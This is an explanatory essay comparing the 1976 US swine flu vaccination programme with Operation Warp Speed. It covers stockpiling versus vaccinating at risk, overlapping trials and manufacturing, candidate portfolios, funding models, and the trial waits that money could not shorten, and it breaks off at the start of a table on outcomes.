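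At the March meeting, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, one of the CDC's advisers, had asked what evidence would lead the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question. At the White House, the deputy budget director, Paul O'Neill, saw no reason to make the president decide twice. As a result, nobody had agreed in advance what would justify stopping, and Ford had little basis for changing course when months passed without another outbreak.

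In June, Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, proposed keeping the swine flu vaccine ready and training local volunteers who could immunise a whole area within a day or two. CDC officials replied that most vaccination campaigns would take two or three months, while a pandemic virus could spread widely in less than two. State officials added that their preparations would lose momentum if paused and be hard to restart. Neustadt and Fineberg think the CDC's study of the idea was too pessimistic, for example in assuming that emergency clinics would close one day a week. One sceptical state health commissioner told them he could have vaccinated his state in six weeks.

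The programme's record gives the CDC some support. The programme vaccinated 6.4 million people in its best reported week, in November. At that rate, the 146 million doses due from manufacturers by mid-January would have taken about 23 weeks to use. An epidemic would have brought more volunteers and willing patients, but probably not enough to immunise the country in a few days.

The side effects also leave open whether immediate vaccination was the right choice. Vaccinating 40 million people immediately, instead of waiting for a second outbreak, would have killed about 20 people at the rate estimated in January 1977. It would still have saved lives on average if the chance of a pandemic, multiplied by the extra deaths that waiting would cause in one, exceeded 20. If the chance was 20%, waiting would have had to cause more than 100 extra deaths in a pandemic, and if it was 2%, more than 1,000.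 Waiting could easily have caused that many in a severe pandemic.

By October, however, the virus had not reappeared for eight months, including the southern hemisphere's influenza season. The case for injecting everyone was much weaker than in March, and the vaccine was now available for use if the virus returned. If the chance of its return had fallen to 0.1%, waiting would have had to cause more than 20,000 extra deaths in an outbreak to justify injecting everyone immediately. The insurance dispute had helped delay the start from July to October, which gave the government about three months to reconsider, but officials spent much of that time trying to get the injections started.

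Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate", but they defend it on the grounds that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. They add that the cost was small compared with that of a pandemic, and that the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome would have seemed slight if swine flu had been spreading. These are good reasons for making the vaccine but weaker ones for giving it before the virus reappeared, because a stockpile would have kept much of the protection without exposing anyone to the side effects.

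### Stockpiling and administering at risk

Stockpiling a vaccine at risk, as Operation Warp Speed later did, can lose only money, whereas administering it at risk may also injure people. Stockpiling also provides most of the time savings. In 1976 manufacturing took months, and vaccinating before an outbreak would have saved only the additional weeks needed to reach people and let immunity develop.

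When injections began in 1955, officials knew that the polio vaccine worked and that children needed it, but they had not done enough to check that each lot was safe. More checking could have reduced that risk. In 1976, further trials of the swine flu vaccine would probably not have revealed the danger, a complication that strikes 1 in 105,000 people. A trial that vaccinated 5,000 people would have had about a 5% chance of including even one case. Only mass use could reveal so rare an effect, so the main way to avoid harming people unnecessarily was to wait until they needed the vaccine.

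A stockpiled vaccine is useful only if it suits the outbreak that follows. In 1976 the government had manufacturers combine the new swine flu vaccine with their existing vaccine against another influenza strain, A/Victoria, in a single injection for elderly and other vulnerable people. When officials suspended the programme in December, they therefore also withdrew the A/Victoria vaccine. The following month A/Victoria influenza broke out in a Miami nursing home. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, could not give vulnerable people the A/Victoria vaccine without also giving them the swine flu vaccine. In February 1977 he released the combined doses for people at high risk and kept the remaining swine flu vaccine in storage.

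## How Operation Warp Speed overlapped vaccine trials with manufacturing

On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme that paid companies to make doses of Covid-19 vaccines while trials were still testing them. It kept the doses in storage until regulators had seen the results. People plainly needed a vaccine, so the risk was that none of the candidates would work, rather than that nobody would need one, as in 1976.

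### A Manhattan Project for vaccines

HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* gives the goal as 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Most of the candidates needed two doses per person, so that might cover only 150 million people. In *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, Perna (2021) told the Senate of a larger goal, enough vaccine for 300 million Americans by mid-2021. Both goals seemed unrealistic to many experts. According to BioCentury, sceptics pointed out that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever gone from discovery to approval in under four years.

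General Gustave Perna, an Army logistics commander, ran operations. Moncef Slaoui, who had led vaccine research at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), was the chief scientist. In an interview for the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020), Slaoui recalled that a former congressman phoned him in late April and asked whether something like the Manhattan Project could produce a vaccine quickly. Slaoui took the job on condition that he had full authority and that politicians did not interfere.

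Robert Kadlec, a health official who helped design Operation Warp Speed, confirmed to D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues that its resemblance to the wartime project was deliberate (*Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*). Both programmes put a scientist and a general in charge, backed several technologies at once, and paid for full-scale production before testing was complete.

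### From genetic sequence to authorisation in eleven months

Developing a vaccine usually takes ten years or more. Companies test it in animals and then in three phases of human trials, each larger than the last. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that two companies said they normally work in sequence partly to limit their financial risk. Each phase is expensive, and some of the ten years is spent waiting for results that help companies decide whether to pay for the next.

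| Stage | Usual practice | Covid vaccines in Warp Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Years of exploratory research | Companies adapted methods they had already developed for other diseases |
| Animal tests | Before human trials | At least half the companies finished some of them later, or relied on tests of similar vaccines |
| Phases 1 and 2: safety, dose and immune response in up to a few hundred people | Mostly one after the other | Companies often combined or overlapped them |
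| Review of results before phase 3 | About 6 months at one company | 3 weeks at the same company |
| Phase 3: protection and safety | Hundreds to thousands of volunteers | Mostly 30,000 or more per trial |
| Large-scale manufacturing | After approval | During the trials |
| Regulator's decision | Full licence, usually with 6 months of safety data | Emergency authorisation, with a median of 2 months |

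The two fastest vaccines came from Moderna, a small American company, and Pfizer, a large one working with the German company BioNTech. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated them.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence |
| 13 January | Moderna and government scientists settle the sequence for their vaccine |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
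| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer both begin phase 3 |
| 9 November | Pfizer announces its first phase 3 result |
| 11 December | The FDA authorises Pfizer's vaccine |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises Moderna's vaccine |

*The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that Moderna took only 63 days to get from a genetic sequence to the first injection of a volunteer. Warp Speed did not contribute to this, because it began two months after that injection. Moderna and Pfizer both used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells to make a protein found on the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Slaoui compared the method to a tape recorder that can play any tape. He estimated that 99% of an mRNA vaccine stays the same from one disease to another, and companies had already spent more than ten years working on that part. Comparing the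 usual ten years with Pfizer's eleven months therefore exaggerates how much time the programme saved.

The programme helped to shorten the gaps between trials. Slaoui said that it planned the three phases in parallel but ran them in sequence, so that a company could start phase 2 the day after it completed phase 1. But GAO found that every company that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 had done so before its phase 1 trial ended. The two accounts may differ mainly because Slaoui counted phase 1 as complete once the FDA agreed that the vaccine was safe enough to go on, whereas a trial formally continues until researchers have finished following its volunteers.

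Money also shortened phase 3 by paying for larger trials. Researchers cannot compare a vaccine with a placebo until enough volunteers have caught the disease. Suppose a trial needs 150 cases in the placebo group, and one in 200 people in that group falls ill each month. A trial of 6,000 people, which Slaoui gave as the FDA's usual minimum, would have 3,000 on the placebo and take ten months. A trial of 30,000 would take two months. The planners also used daily forecasts of the epidemic to put trial sites where they expected many infections. Volunteers in a trial do not get in each other's way, so enlarging a trial avoids the poor returns that often come from adding people to a single step, as on the crowded building jobs that Kelley and Walker described.

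### What the government bought before the results

Warp Speed's money let companies start preparing phase 3 sites while they were still applying for permission to start phase 1. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes a federal network of trial sites and laboratories, conceived in April 2020, that used similar protocols for the different vaccines, partly to allow comparison between them. A shared network was also a safer purchase than a set of sites for one candidate, because it would still be useful if that candidate failed.

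The government took a larger risk on manufacturing. It paid to build or refit factories, install equipment, and hire and train staff, so that production lines would be ready for FDA inspection when the trials ended. In June 2020 it placed a $628 million order with the manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions, partly to reserve and expand factory capacity. In July it placed a $265 million order with Texas A&M University and Fujifilm. In August it paid a company in Michigan $160 million for capacity to put finished vaccines and drugs into sterile containers.

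Operation Warp Speed also bought supplies that any of the vaccines might need. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2020) lists $204 million for glass vials from Corning, $143 million for coated plastic vials from another company, and $138 million for prefilled syringes. These purchases were less risky than a production line for one vaccine, because the vials could have held another vaccine if Moderna's had failed.

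By January 2021, five of the six companies in the programme had started commercial-scale manufacturing, although the FDA had authorised only two of their vaccines. An official quoted by the 433rd Airlift Wing had promised that once a vaccine proved safe and effective, there would not be "a day's delay due to manufacturing ramp-up timelines". This was accurate for the first doses, as deliveries of both vaccines began within 24 hours of authorisation, but later doses arrived more slowly than planned.

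The rule for starting a stage early explains why a government might accept such poor odds. At a 20% chance of success, the time saved must be worth at least four times the money at risk. Slaoui put the cost of the pandemic at $20 billion a day, so risking $1 billion would be worthwhile if it prevented about five hours' worth of those losses. A vaccine does not end a pandemic immediately, but the potential savings were large enough to justify the risk despite that delay.

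### What regulators still required

Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* reports that Slaoui said his team had worked out which parts of vaccine development it could speed up and which it should not. All six companies tested their vaccines on a small number of people before starting large trials. The FDA insisted on phase 3 results before it would authorise any vaccine for the public, a stricter standard than the law on emergency authorisation, which requires only evidence that a product "may be effective" and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks.

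According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2020), the FDA required a vaccine to reduce infection or serious illness by at least 50% compared with a placebo, and at least half the volunteers had to have been observed for two months or more after their last dose. Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines both showed about 95% efficacy. Developers also continued to pause trials when a possible safety problem appeared. AstraZeneca paused its phase 3 trial on 9 September after a volunteer developed an unexplained illness, and the American part did not resume until late October. Janssen, the vaccine arm of Johnson & Johnson, paused its trial in October for a similar reason.

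The main concession was accepting two months of safety data instead of the usual six. Unlike building factories early, this added a little uncertainty about safety in return for an earlier vaccine. The FDA had some evidence that the uncertainty was small, because most vaccine side effects appear within six weeks. The trials' size also helped, although even a trial that vaccinated 15,000 people would probably have missed a complication as rare as the one in 1976.

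Haste may also have led to larger doses than people needed. One company told GAO that it had no time to find the smallest effective dose, so it chose one that volunteers tolerated and that seemed most likely to work. The company recognised that this dose might be larger than necessary. If half as much would have protected people equally well, the same factory could have supplied twice as many doses.

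### Eight planned candidates, six funded

By May 2020, officials had picked 14 promising candidates from more than 100 in development. They planned to narrow these to about eight for early trials and then three to five for large trials, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *COVID-19 and Vaccines*. This resembles Nelson's advice to run many routes while they are cheap and then choose. But Warp Speed later paid for large-scale manufacturing of every candidate it kept, so like Groves it also ran parallel routes at the expensive stage.

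Slaoui wanted two vaccines from each of four technologies, to guard against failure, delay and poor execution. His concern about delay echoes Conant's warning about unconsciously backing the slower horse. The four technologies were:

- *mRNA*, which no licensed vaccine had used before.
- *Non-replicating viral vectors*, in which a harmless virus that cannot multiply carries the genetic instructions into cells.
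- *Protein vaccines*, which contain the virus's protein itself and an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Several established vaccines, including one for hepatitis B, use this method.
- *Replicating viral vectors*, which work like the others but can multiply in the body.

To qualify, a candidate had to be able to enter phase 3 between July and November 2020, and its maker had to show that it could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by the middle of 2021. In August Slaoui and his colleague Matthew Hepburn were still writing of "advancing eight vaccines in parallel", in an article quoted in Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*. But the programme only ever announced six, and none of them used a replicating vector. (The Congressional Research Service counts a seventh candidate, from Merck and the non-profit organisation IAVI, which had received $38 million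 for early development.)

| Company | Technology | Contracts by December 2020 | Start of phase 3 | Outcome in the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses | 27 July 2020 | Authorised December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $955 million for development, $3.1 billion for 200 million doses | 27 July 2020 | Authorised December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $456 million for development, $1 billion for 100 million doses | 22 September 2020 | Authorised February 2021 |
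| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Viral vector | $1.2 billion for 300 million doses | 31 August 2020 | Never authorised, though other countries used it |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion for 100 million doses | September 2020, in Britain | Authorised July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $31 million for development, $2.04 billion for 100 million doses | After January 2021 | Never authorised |

Janssen's vaccine needed one dose and the others two, so these contracts covered 500 million people, far more than the population of the United States. The government had ordered enough to allow for several candidates failing. It needed some of that margin, because the doses it had ordered from Pfizer and Moderna by December would have covered only 150 million people.

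Four of the six vaccine candidates reached the American public, but the two mRNA vaccines accounted for most of the doses. D'Souza and colleagues note that regulators restricted the use of some of the others after finding extremely rare side effects, especially in younger people. Having several successful vaccines was therefore useful even after the first had arrived.

### Vaccines that fail together

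Spreading the money over several technologies made it less likely that every candidate would fail for the same reason. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much this matters, using the candidates that existed in August 2020.

In the model, a vaccine can fail at four levels. There is a 10% chance that no vaccine will work against Covid. Each technology has a 20% chance of failing, except mRNA, which has a 40% chance because it was unproven. Each variant of a technology has a further 20% chance of failing. A candidate that has reached phase 3 has a 50% chance of failing for reasons specific to that candidate.

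Some of the leading candidates used inactivated virus, which is virus that the manufacturer has killed, as in Salk's polio vaccine. The chance of success for one of these in phase 3 is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28.8%

For an mRNA vaccine in phase 3, it is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 21.6%

D’Souza and colleagues use these estimates to ask which four vaccines a government should back if it wants at least one to work. The obvious choice is the four with the best individual chances, which are three inactivated vaccines and one viral vector, each at 28.8%. If their failures were unrelated, the chance of at least one success would be

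1 − (1 − 0.288)^4 = 74.3%

But the three inactivated vaccines depend on the same technology. Leaving aside for now the 10% chance that no vaccine works, that technology and its variant succeed 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). When they do, the chance that at least one of the three candidates also succeeds is 87.5%, since each has an even chance. Together these give the group a 56% chance of producing a vaccine. The viral vector has a 32% chance (0.64 × 0.5). Both groups therefore fail with probability 0.44 × 0.68, and the chance of at least one success is

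0.9 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.68) = 63.1%

Treating the failures as unrelated overstates the chance of success by 11 percentage points.

Now suppose the government replaces one of the inactivated vaccines with an mRNA vaccine. The remaining two inactivated vaccines have a 48% chance of producing a success between them (0.64 × 0.75), and the mRNA vaccine has a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5). The total becomes

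0.9 × (1 − 0.52 × 0.68 × 0.76) = 65.8%

Replacing a third inactivated vaccine with an mRNA vaccine makes the group more likely to succeed, even though the mRNA vaccine is less likely to succeed than the one it replaces. The third inactivated vaccine would help only if inactivated vaccines work and the other two candidates still fail, whereas the mRNA vaccine can succeed even if inactivated vaccines do not work.

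Each further candidate adds less than the one before. The best six in the model have a 74.5% chance of at least one success, and the best twenty have an 87.3% chance. No number of candidates can raise that chance above 90%, because it is possible that no vaccine works. Athey and some of her colleagues had nevertheless urged the government in 2020 to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidates. If a success were worth $1 trillion, going from six candidates to twenty would be worth $128 billion on average.

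That argument depends on the government being able to buy enough capacity for all of them. The model behind it has a baseline assumption that capacity costs the same per dose however much the government buys, but most of the world's vaccine factories were already busy in 2020. The probabilities are also uncertain. Some experts thought mRNA had almost no chance, and its success does not show that 21.6% was the right estimate.

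Warp Speed did not follow the model's ranking and chose no inactivated vaccines, although one ranked first. Manufacturers have to grow the virus to make an inactivated vaccine. The technologies Warp Speed chose avoid this step, which speeds up development and removes a safety problem. The ranking is based only on whether a vaccine will work, but Warp Speed also needed to know how soon companies could develop it and how much they could make.

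### Paying for attempts and paying for doses

Push funding pays for attempts whether or not they succeed, while pull funding pays only for success. D'Souza and colleagues use a hypothetical example to compare the costs of the two. The government wants two companies to try to develop a vaccine and build capacity at risk. Each company would need to invest $1 billion, but one has a 50% chance of success and the other has a 10% chance.

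With push funding, it pays each company's costs and spends $2 billion. With pull funding, it promises a reward to any company that succeeds. The weaker company will take part only if the reward is at least $10 billion, since it has a one in ten chance of earning it. The government has to pay the same reward to the stronger company if that one succeeds, so its expected spending is

$10 billion × (0.5 + 0.1) = $6 billion

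All of the extra $4 billion goes to the stronger company, which would have taken part for a reward of $2 billion. If the government could offer each company its own reward, pull funding would also cost $2 billion on average (0.5 × $2 billion + 0.1 × $10 billion). But the government would need to know each company's chances of success, which companies have good reason to understate.

Pull funding is also a weak incentive for speed. A company that sells a billion courses of vaccine at $40 earns $40 billion whether it delivers them in a month or a year, but the faster schedule takes twelve times the capacity. Penalties for lateness may not solve this. When AstraZeneca delivered only a third of the 300 million doses it owed the European Union by the agreed date, the EU asked a court for €10 per dose for each day of delay. Athey and colleagues report that the judge relaxed the deadline and capped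 the penalty at €10 per dose in total. With push funding, a government can pay a company to build the capacity early.

With push funding, a company gets the money even if it fails, so it may exaggerate its costs or take part with a vaccine it does not believe in. Athey and colleagues therefore recommend that the government pay about 85% of the costs in advance and that the company recover the rest only if it succeeds. In the example with two companies, the government would pay $1.7 billion in advance. The weaker company would have $150 million of its own at stake and would need a reward of $1.5 billion, which adds $900 million to the government's expected spending. The total of $2.6 billion is somewhat more than push funding alone would cost, but both companies would lose money if they failed.

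Warp Speed used both push funding, which paid for trials and factories, and advance purchase contracts, which promised a price per dose before the vaccines were authorised. The contracts rewarded companies for producing something they could make in bulk. Warp Speed used both methods partly because nobody knew which would work better, and having no vaccine would have been far worse than wasting a billion dollars. To agree terms quickly, officials made most of these deals under a special authority that exempts them from many federal purchasing rules. GAO had warned that such deals can reduce accountability.

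Pfizer was the exception because it refused development money. On 22 July it signed a contract to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each, if the FDA authorised the vaccine. Pfizer would bear the loss if the vaccine failed. The Congressional Research Service groups AstraZeneca and Novavax with Pfizer because they too received no separate development contracts. However, their agreements paid for manufacturing before the results were known, which is a form of push funding, so D'Souza and colleagues seem right to treat only Pfizer as having declined it.

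Pfizer and Moderna started phase 3 trials on the same day and won authorisation a week apart, which suggests that a company as large as Pfizer could move quickly without push funding. Moderna might not have been able to, as D'Souza and colleagues doubt that such a small company could have raised enough money in time to run a huge trial and build enough manufacturing capacity to supply much of the country.

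## The steps in the Covid vaccine effort that money did not shorten

Pfizer had plenty of money and tens of thousands of volunteers, but its phase 3 trial still took 110 days to produce the data the FDA wanted. Most of that time was spent waiting for volunteers to develop an immune response, for some of them to catch Covid, and for side effects to appear. The vaccine was then in short supply for months, even though the factories had started early.

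### The waits inside a vaccine trial

Volunteers in Pfizer's and Moderna's trials each received two injections. The FDA's 2020 briefing to its advisers gives Pfizer's schedule, and Physician's Weekly gives Moderna's.

| Wait | Pfizer | Moderna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between the two doses | 21 days | 28 days |
| For immunity to develop before illnesses count | 7 days after dose two | 14 days after dose two |
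| For enough volunteers to fall ill | At least 164 for the final analysis | 196 in the main results |
| For side effects to appear | Median of 2 months after dose two | Median of 2 months after dose two |

The second dose was there for a biological reason. In Pfizer's early trials, one dose raised the level of virus-blocking antibodies only modestly, and the second raised it much further, according to Pfizer and BioNTech's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document*. A single dose would have saved three weeks, but it might not have passed. Between the two doses, 39 people in the vaccine group and 82 in the placebo group fell ill, an efficacy of 52%. That was just above the FDA's 50% minimum, but the FDA also wanted the margin of error to stay above 30%, and here it reached down to 29.5%. (This is a little harsh on the single dose, since it counts the first 12 days or so, before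 any protection had developed.)

The early trials also involved waiting. Pfizer began them in April 2020 and started phase 3 on 27 July. It tested two candidate vaccines side by side, but for each one it gave a low dose to a few younger adults and reviewed the results before moving on to higher doses and older people. Testing all doses and age groups at once would have been quicker, but it would have exposed people to high doses before anyone knew whether low ones were safe.

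### Counting infections

If a vaccine does nothing, the infections in a trial should split about evenly between the vaccine and placebo groups, but a small number can easily split unevenly by chance. With eight infections, a useless vaccine has a 14% chance of doing at least as well as two in the vaccine group and six in the placebo group. Pfizer therefore planned its final analysis for when at least 164 volunteers had fallen ill. The time this takes is roughly

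months of waiting = infections needed / (participants × monthly infection rate)

About 35,000 of Pfizer's volunteers counted towards the main result. Researchers watched them for an average of 46 days each, starting a week after the second dose, and 170 fell ill, 162 of them in the placebo group. That is a rate of about 0.32% a month across both groups, so the wait for 164 infections was about

164 / (35,000 × 0.0032) = 1.5 months

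or 45 days. The rate in the placebo group alone was about 0.6% a month. A good vaccine slows the count, because it prevents most of the infections in half the trial, but it also needs fewer infections to prove itself. Pfizer had planned earlier looks at the data after 62, 92 and 120 infections, and could declare success at any of them if the evidence was strong enough. At the same rate, 62 infections would take only 17 days.

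The next table shows what adding volunteers could and could not do, assuming everyone receives the first dose on the same day. Infections start to count on day 28, and the two months of safety follow-up end on day 82.

| Volunteers who count | Monthly infection rate | Day of the 164th infection | Earliest day with all the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17,500 | 0.32% | 117 | 117 |
| 35,000 | 0.32% | 73 | 82 |
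| 70,000 | 0.32% | 50 | 82 |
| 35,000 | 0.08% | 206 | 206 |
| 70,000 | 0.08% | 117 | 117 |

Doubling the number of volunteers halves the wait for infections, but going from 35,000 to 70,000 would not have brought the vaccine any sooner. With 35,000, the safety follow-up determined the finish date, and the wait for infections could have lasted about nine days longer without delaying it. Pfizer had expanded its trial to about 44,000 people, more than the number who counted towards the result, so that infections would accumulate quickly. The calculation suggests that this was about as large as the trial could usefully be for speed alone.

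The real trial took 28 days longer than the 82 days in the table because volunteers enrolled gradually. Money can speed up enrollment by paying for more clinics and more staff to recruit people, but even enrolling everyone on the first day would have saved only those 28 days.

The time a trial took depended as much on the state of the epidemic as on the trial's size. Fink (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines*, told the FDA's advisers that cases, hospital admissions and deaths had all risen in the United States since their meeting on 22 October. The rise in cases helped the trials finish sooner. At a quarter of the infection rate, the same trial would have needed another four months. Doubling its size would then have saved 89 days, so spending money on a larger trial saves the most time when the disease is scarce.

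### Two months to look for side effects

The FDA's two months of follow-up covered the six weeks in which most side effects appear, and gave officials some assurance that protection would not fade immediately. Extra volunteers are a poor substitute for that time. With roughly 19,000 vaccinated people in its main safety group, Pfizer's trial had about an 85% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 10,000. More volunteers would have raised that chance, but following even a million people for one week would not reveal a reaction that begins in the fifth week.

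This wait was partly a choice, however. Six weeks of it came from biology, and the FDA could have shortened the rest by accepting more uncertainty. The requirement probably delayed Pfizer only slightly. The company announced its first result on 9 November and applied for authorisation on 20 November, so it waited at most 11 days for the safety data after learning that the vaccine worked. Even so, nobody had data beyond two months when regulators first authorised the vaccine, as *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) points out, and only longer follow-up could show how long protection lasted.

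The FDA then took three weeks to review the application. Britain's regulator authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA did, which suggests the review could have been somewhat faster.

### Why the doses came slowly

By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses to the government, which GAO puts at 32% of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna were due to supply by the end of March. (D'Souza and colleagues give 200 million for each company, but GAO's percentage is correct only if that was the combined total.) To meet the deadline, the companies had to release about 2.3 million doses a day in February and March, nearly double their average since the first authorisation. The country had received roughly 200 million doses by early April, some of them from Janssen, so the shortfall amounted to a delay of weeks. However, doses were scarcest in January,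 when the American epidemic was at its peak.

Starting a factory early moves its whole schedule earlier but doesn't shorten any of the steps. Once the equipment and staff are in place, a company has to make trial batches and then validate the process, which means showing that it reliably produces the same vaccine. Validation needs a working production line, so it cannot overlap much with building one. One company told GAO that vaccine factories generally build up to full output gradually.

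Novavax began phase 3 in Britain in September 2020, but by 2 February 2021 it had still not finished scaling up and validating its manufacturing. A faster trial would have helped Novavax little at that point, because it could not yet make the vaccine in bulk.

Much of the trouble came from companies competing for the same factories and supplies at the same time. Most vaccine factories were already busy, so companies had to build new capacity or displace other production. Plants that could put finished vaccine into vials and syringes were also scarce. One factory had trouble getting chemicals and the disposable bags that line its reactors, and waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week. A production line needs all its supplies, so one late item can delay the whole line.

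Skilled workers were even harder to secure with money. The same factory struggled to hire middle and senior managers, who are responsible for safety and quality. The government arranged visas for foreign technicians who could install and test equipment made abroad, and asked for 16 Defense Department staff to work in quality control at two sites until the companies could hire their own.

Officials also used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', on 18 supply contracts. Priority helps the buyer who gets it, but it does not produce more reactor bags, and someone else has to wait longer. The programme's six vaccines competed with each other for supplies, and officials drew up a list of critical ones that all six needed. When parallel routes draw on the same scarce materials, each may go more slowly than it would have alone.

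### Research that was already done

Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after China published the virus's genetic sequence. It could do this because scientists had spent years on three problems that any mRNA vaccine against a coronavirus would have to solve.

The first step was identifying the vaccine's target. Coronaviruses use a spike protein to enter human cells, and research on SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, had shown that antibodies against the spike can block infection. Without this research, a company would have had to find the right target before it could design a vaccine.

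The coronavirus spike protein is unstable. It changes shape when it fuses with a cell, and antibodies work best if they recognise the shape it has before fusion. In 2017, researchers working on MERS reported that changing two of the protein's building blocks to proline, a stiff amino acid, holds the spike in the earlier shape. Pfizer and Moderna both used these two changes in their Covid vaccines.

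The third problem was getting mRNA into cells and having them make enough protein from it. Ordinary mRNA triggers the body's defenses against foreign genetic material, and cells then make less of the protein. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported in 2005 that chemically altered mRNA largely avoids this. Other researchers had spent years developing tiny fat droplets to carry mRNA into cells. Pfizer and BioNTech used droplets made of four kinds of fat.

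D'Souza and colleagues argue that Warp Speed could not have met its schedule without this research, much of it publicly funded. Earlier safety testing also saved time. One company told GAO that it already had more than ten animal safety studies of vaccines made by the same method, so it did not need to repeat them for Covid before going ahead.

Without the mRNA research, the world would probably still have had Covid vaccines by early 2021, although less effective ones. China approved a vaccine made from killed virus at the end of December 2020, within three weeks of the FDA's authorisation of Pfizer's. Salk used the same method for his polio vaccine in the 1950s, and it needs neither altered mRNA nor a stabilised spike protein.

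The main danger is a disease that scientists understand too poorly for any method to work. In 1918, American laboratories rushed out influenza vaccines, and doctors gave them to large numbers of people. Many researchers thought that a bacterium caused influenza, so they made the vaccines from bacteria. At best, these might have prevented some of the pneumonia that often followed influenza. British scientists did not isolate the human influenza virus until 1933. When the US Army set out to develop a vaccine in 1941, it knew what to put in it, and the government licensed one in 1945.

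HIV is a more recent example. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later, despite heavy spending, there was no licensed vaccine, because the virus mutates quickly and evades the immune system in ways nobody has learned to overcome. D'Souza and colleagues similarly think that cancer may need research so basic that discoveries have to build on one another, which would make a crash programme a poor way to fund it.

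### Doing the slow work before the outbreak

Some steps cannot go faster, but a sponsor can still do them earlier. This is the idea behind the 100 Days Mission of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership founded in 2017 to fund vaccines against epidemic diseases. The mission, which CEPI proposed in 2021 and G7 leaders backed that June, aims to have a vaccine ready for its first authorisation, and for manufacture at scale, within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. For Covid, the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine came 326 days after China published the virus's genetic sequence.

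No budget could fit the 2020 process into 100 days. With the waits in Pfizer's trial, phase 3 alone would take 82 days even with perfect recruitment. That would leave 18 days for designing the vaccine, making the first batches, running the early trials and reviewing the results. In 2020, Moderna needed 63 days just to reach its first volunteer.

CEPI plans to carry out much of that process before an outbreak. Scientists would develop prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause a pandemic, and use them to establish the best target, the dose and whether the method is generally safe. They would also try to learn what level of antibodies protects people. When a new virus appeared, a company could adapt the nearest prototype and test whether volunteers made enough antibodies. On Pfizer's schedule, that test would take about 28 days, and it would not require waiting for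 volunteers to become infected. Networks of trial sites and factories would already be ready.

Regulators accept something similar for seasonal influenza vaccines, whose strains change regularly without a new efficacy trial each time. But the 1976 swine flu vaccine was also a familiar product with a new strain, and reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome emerged only after mass vaccination had begun. When people first received a 100-day vaccine, there would be less evidence about that particular product than there was about Pfizer's in December 2020. That may be justified in a severe pandemic, when waiting also kills people, but part of the time saved would come from accepting more risk to the people vaccinated.

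The preparation can also go to waste. A prototype helps only if the next virus resembles it, and most of the virus families will not cause a pandemic in any given decade. This is at-risk spending on a longer timescale, and harder to defend in a budget because there is no emergency.

American support for mRNA vaccine development fell sharply in 2025. In May the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled its funding for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against pandemic influenza. In August it announced it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines do not protect well against infections of the upper airways such as Covid and influenza. HHS said it would favour other methods, including vaccines made from whole killed viruses, and planned to begin trials of broad influenza vaccines of that kind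 in 2026.

mRNA vaccines do protect less well against mild infection than against severe disease, and their protection against infection fades within months. In an emergency, though, their main attraction is speed. CEPI took up some of the abandoned work. In December 2025 it agreed to contribute up to $54.3 million to a phase 3 trial of Moderna's pandemic influenza vaccine, which the company planned to start in early 2026.

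## What Operation Warp Speed cost, wasted and gained

Estimates of Operation Warp Speed's cost vary widely. Most official accounts put the total at $18 billion. D'Souza and colleagues report that some officials, including Robert Kadlec and Paul Mango, one of the programme's leaders, put it at $26 billion to $30 billion. Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) gives a figure of about $13 billion.

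The totals probably cover different spending, although D'Souza and colleagues do not break them down. The six vaccine companies' contracts up to December 2020 come to $12.3 billion, and the orders for factory space, vials and syringes described earlier bring this to almost $13.9 billion. The lowest total therefore looks like the cost of the vaccine contracts alone. The higher totals may include some of what Warp Speed spent on Covid treatments and diagnostic tests, and what the government spent on later orders of doses.

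### Vaccines that came late or not at all

This table groups the $12.3 billion by what happened to each vaccine in the United States.

| Outcome | Companies | Contracts by December 2020 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
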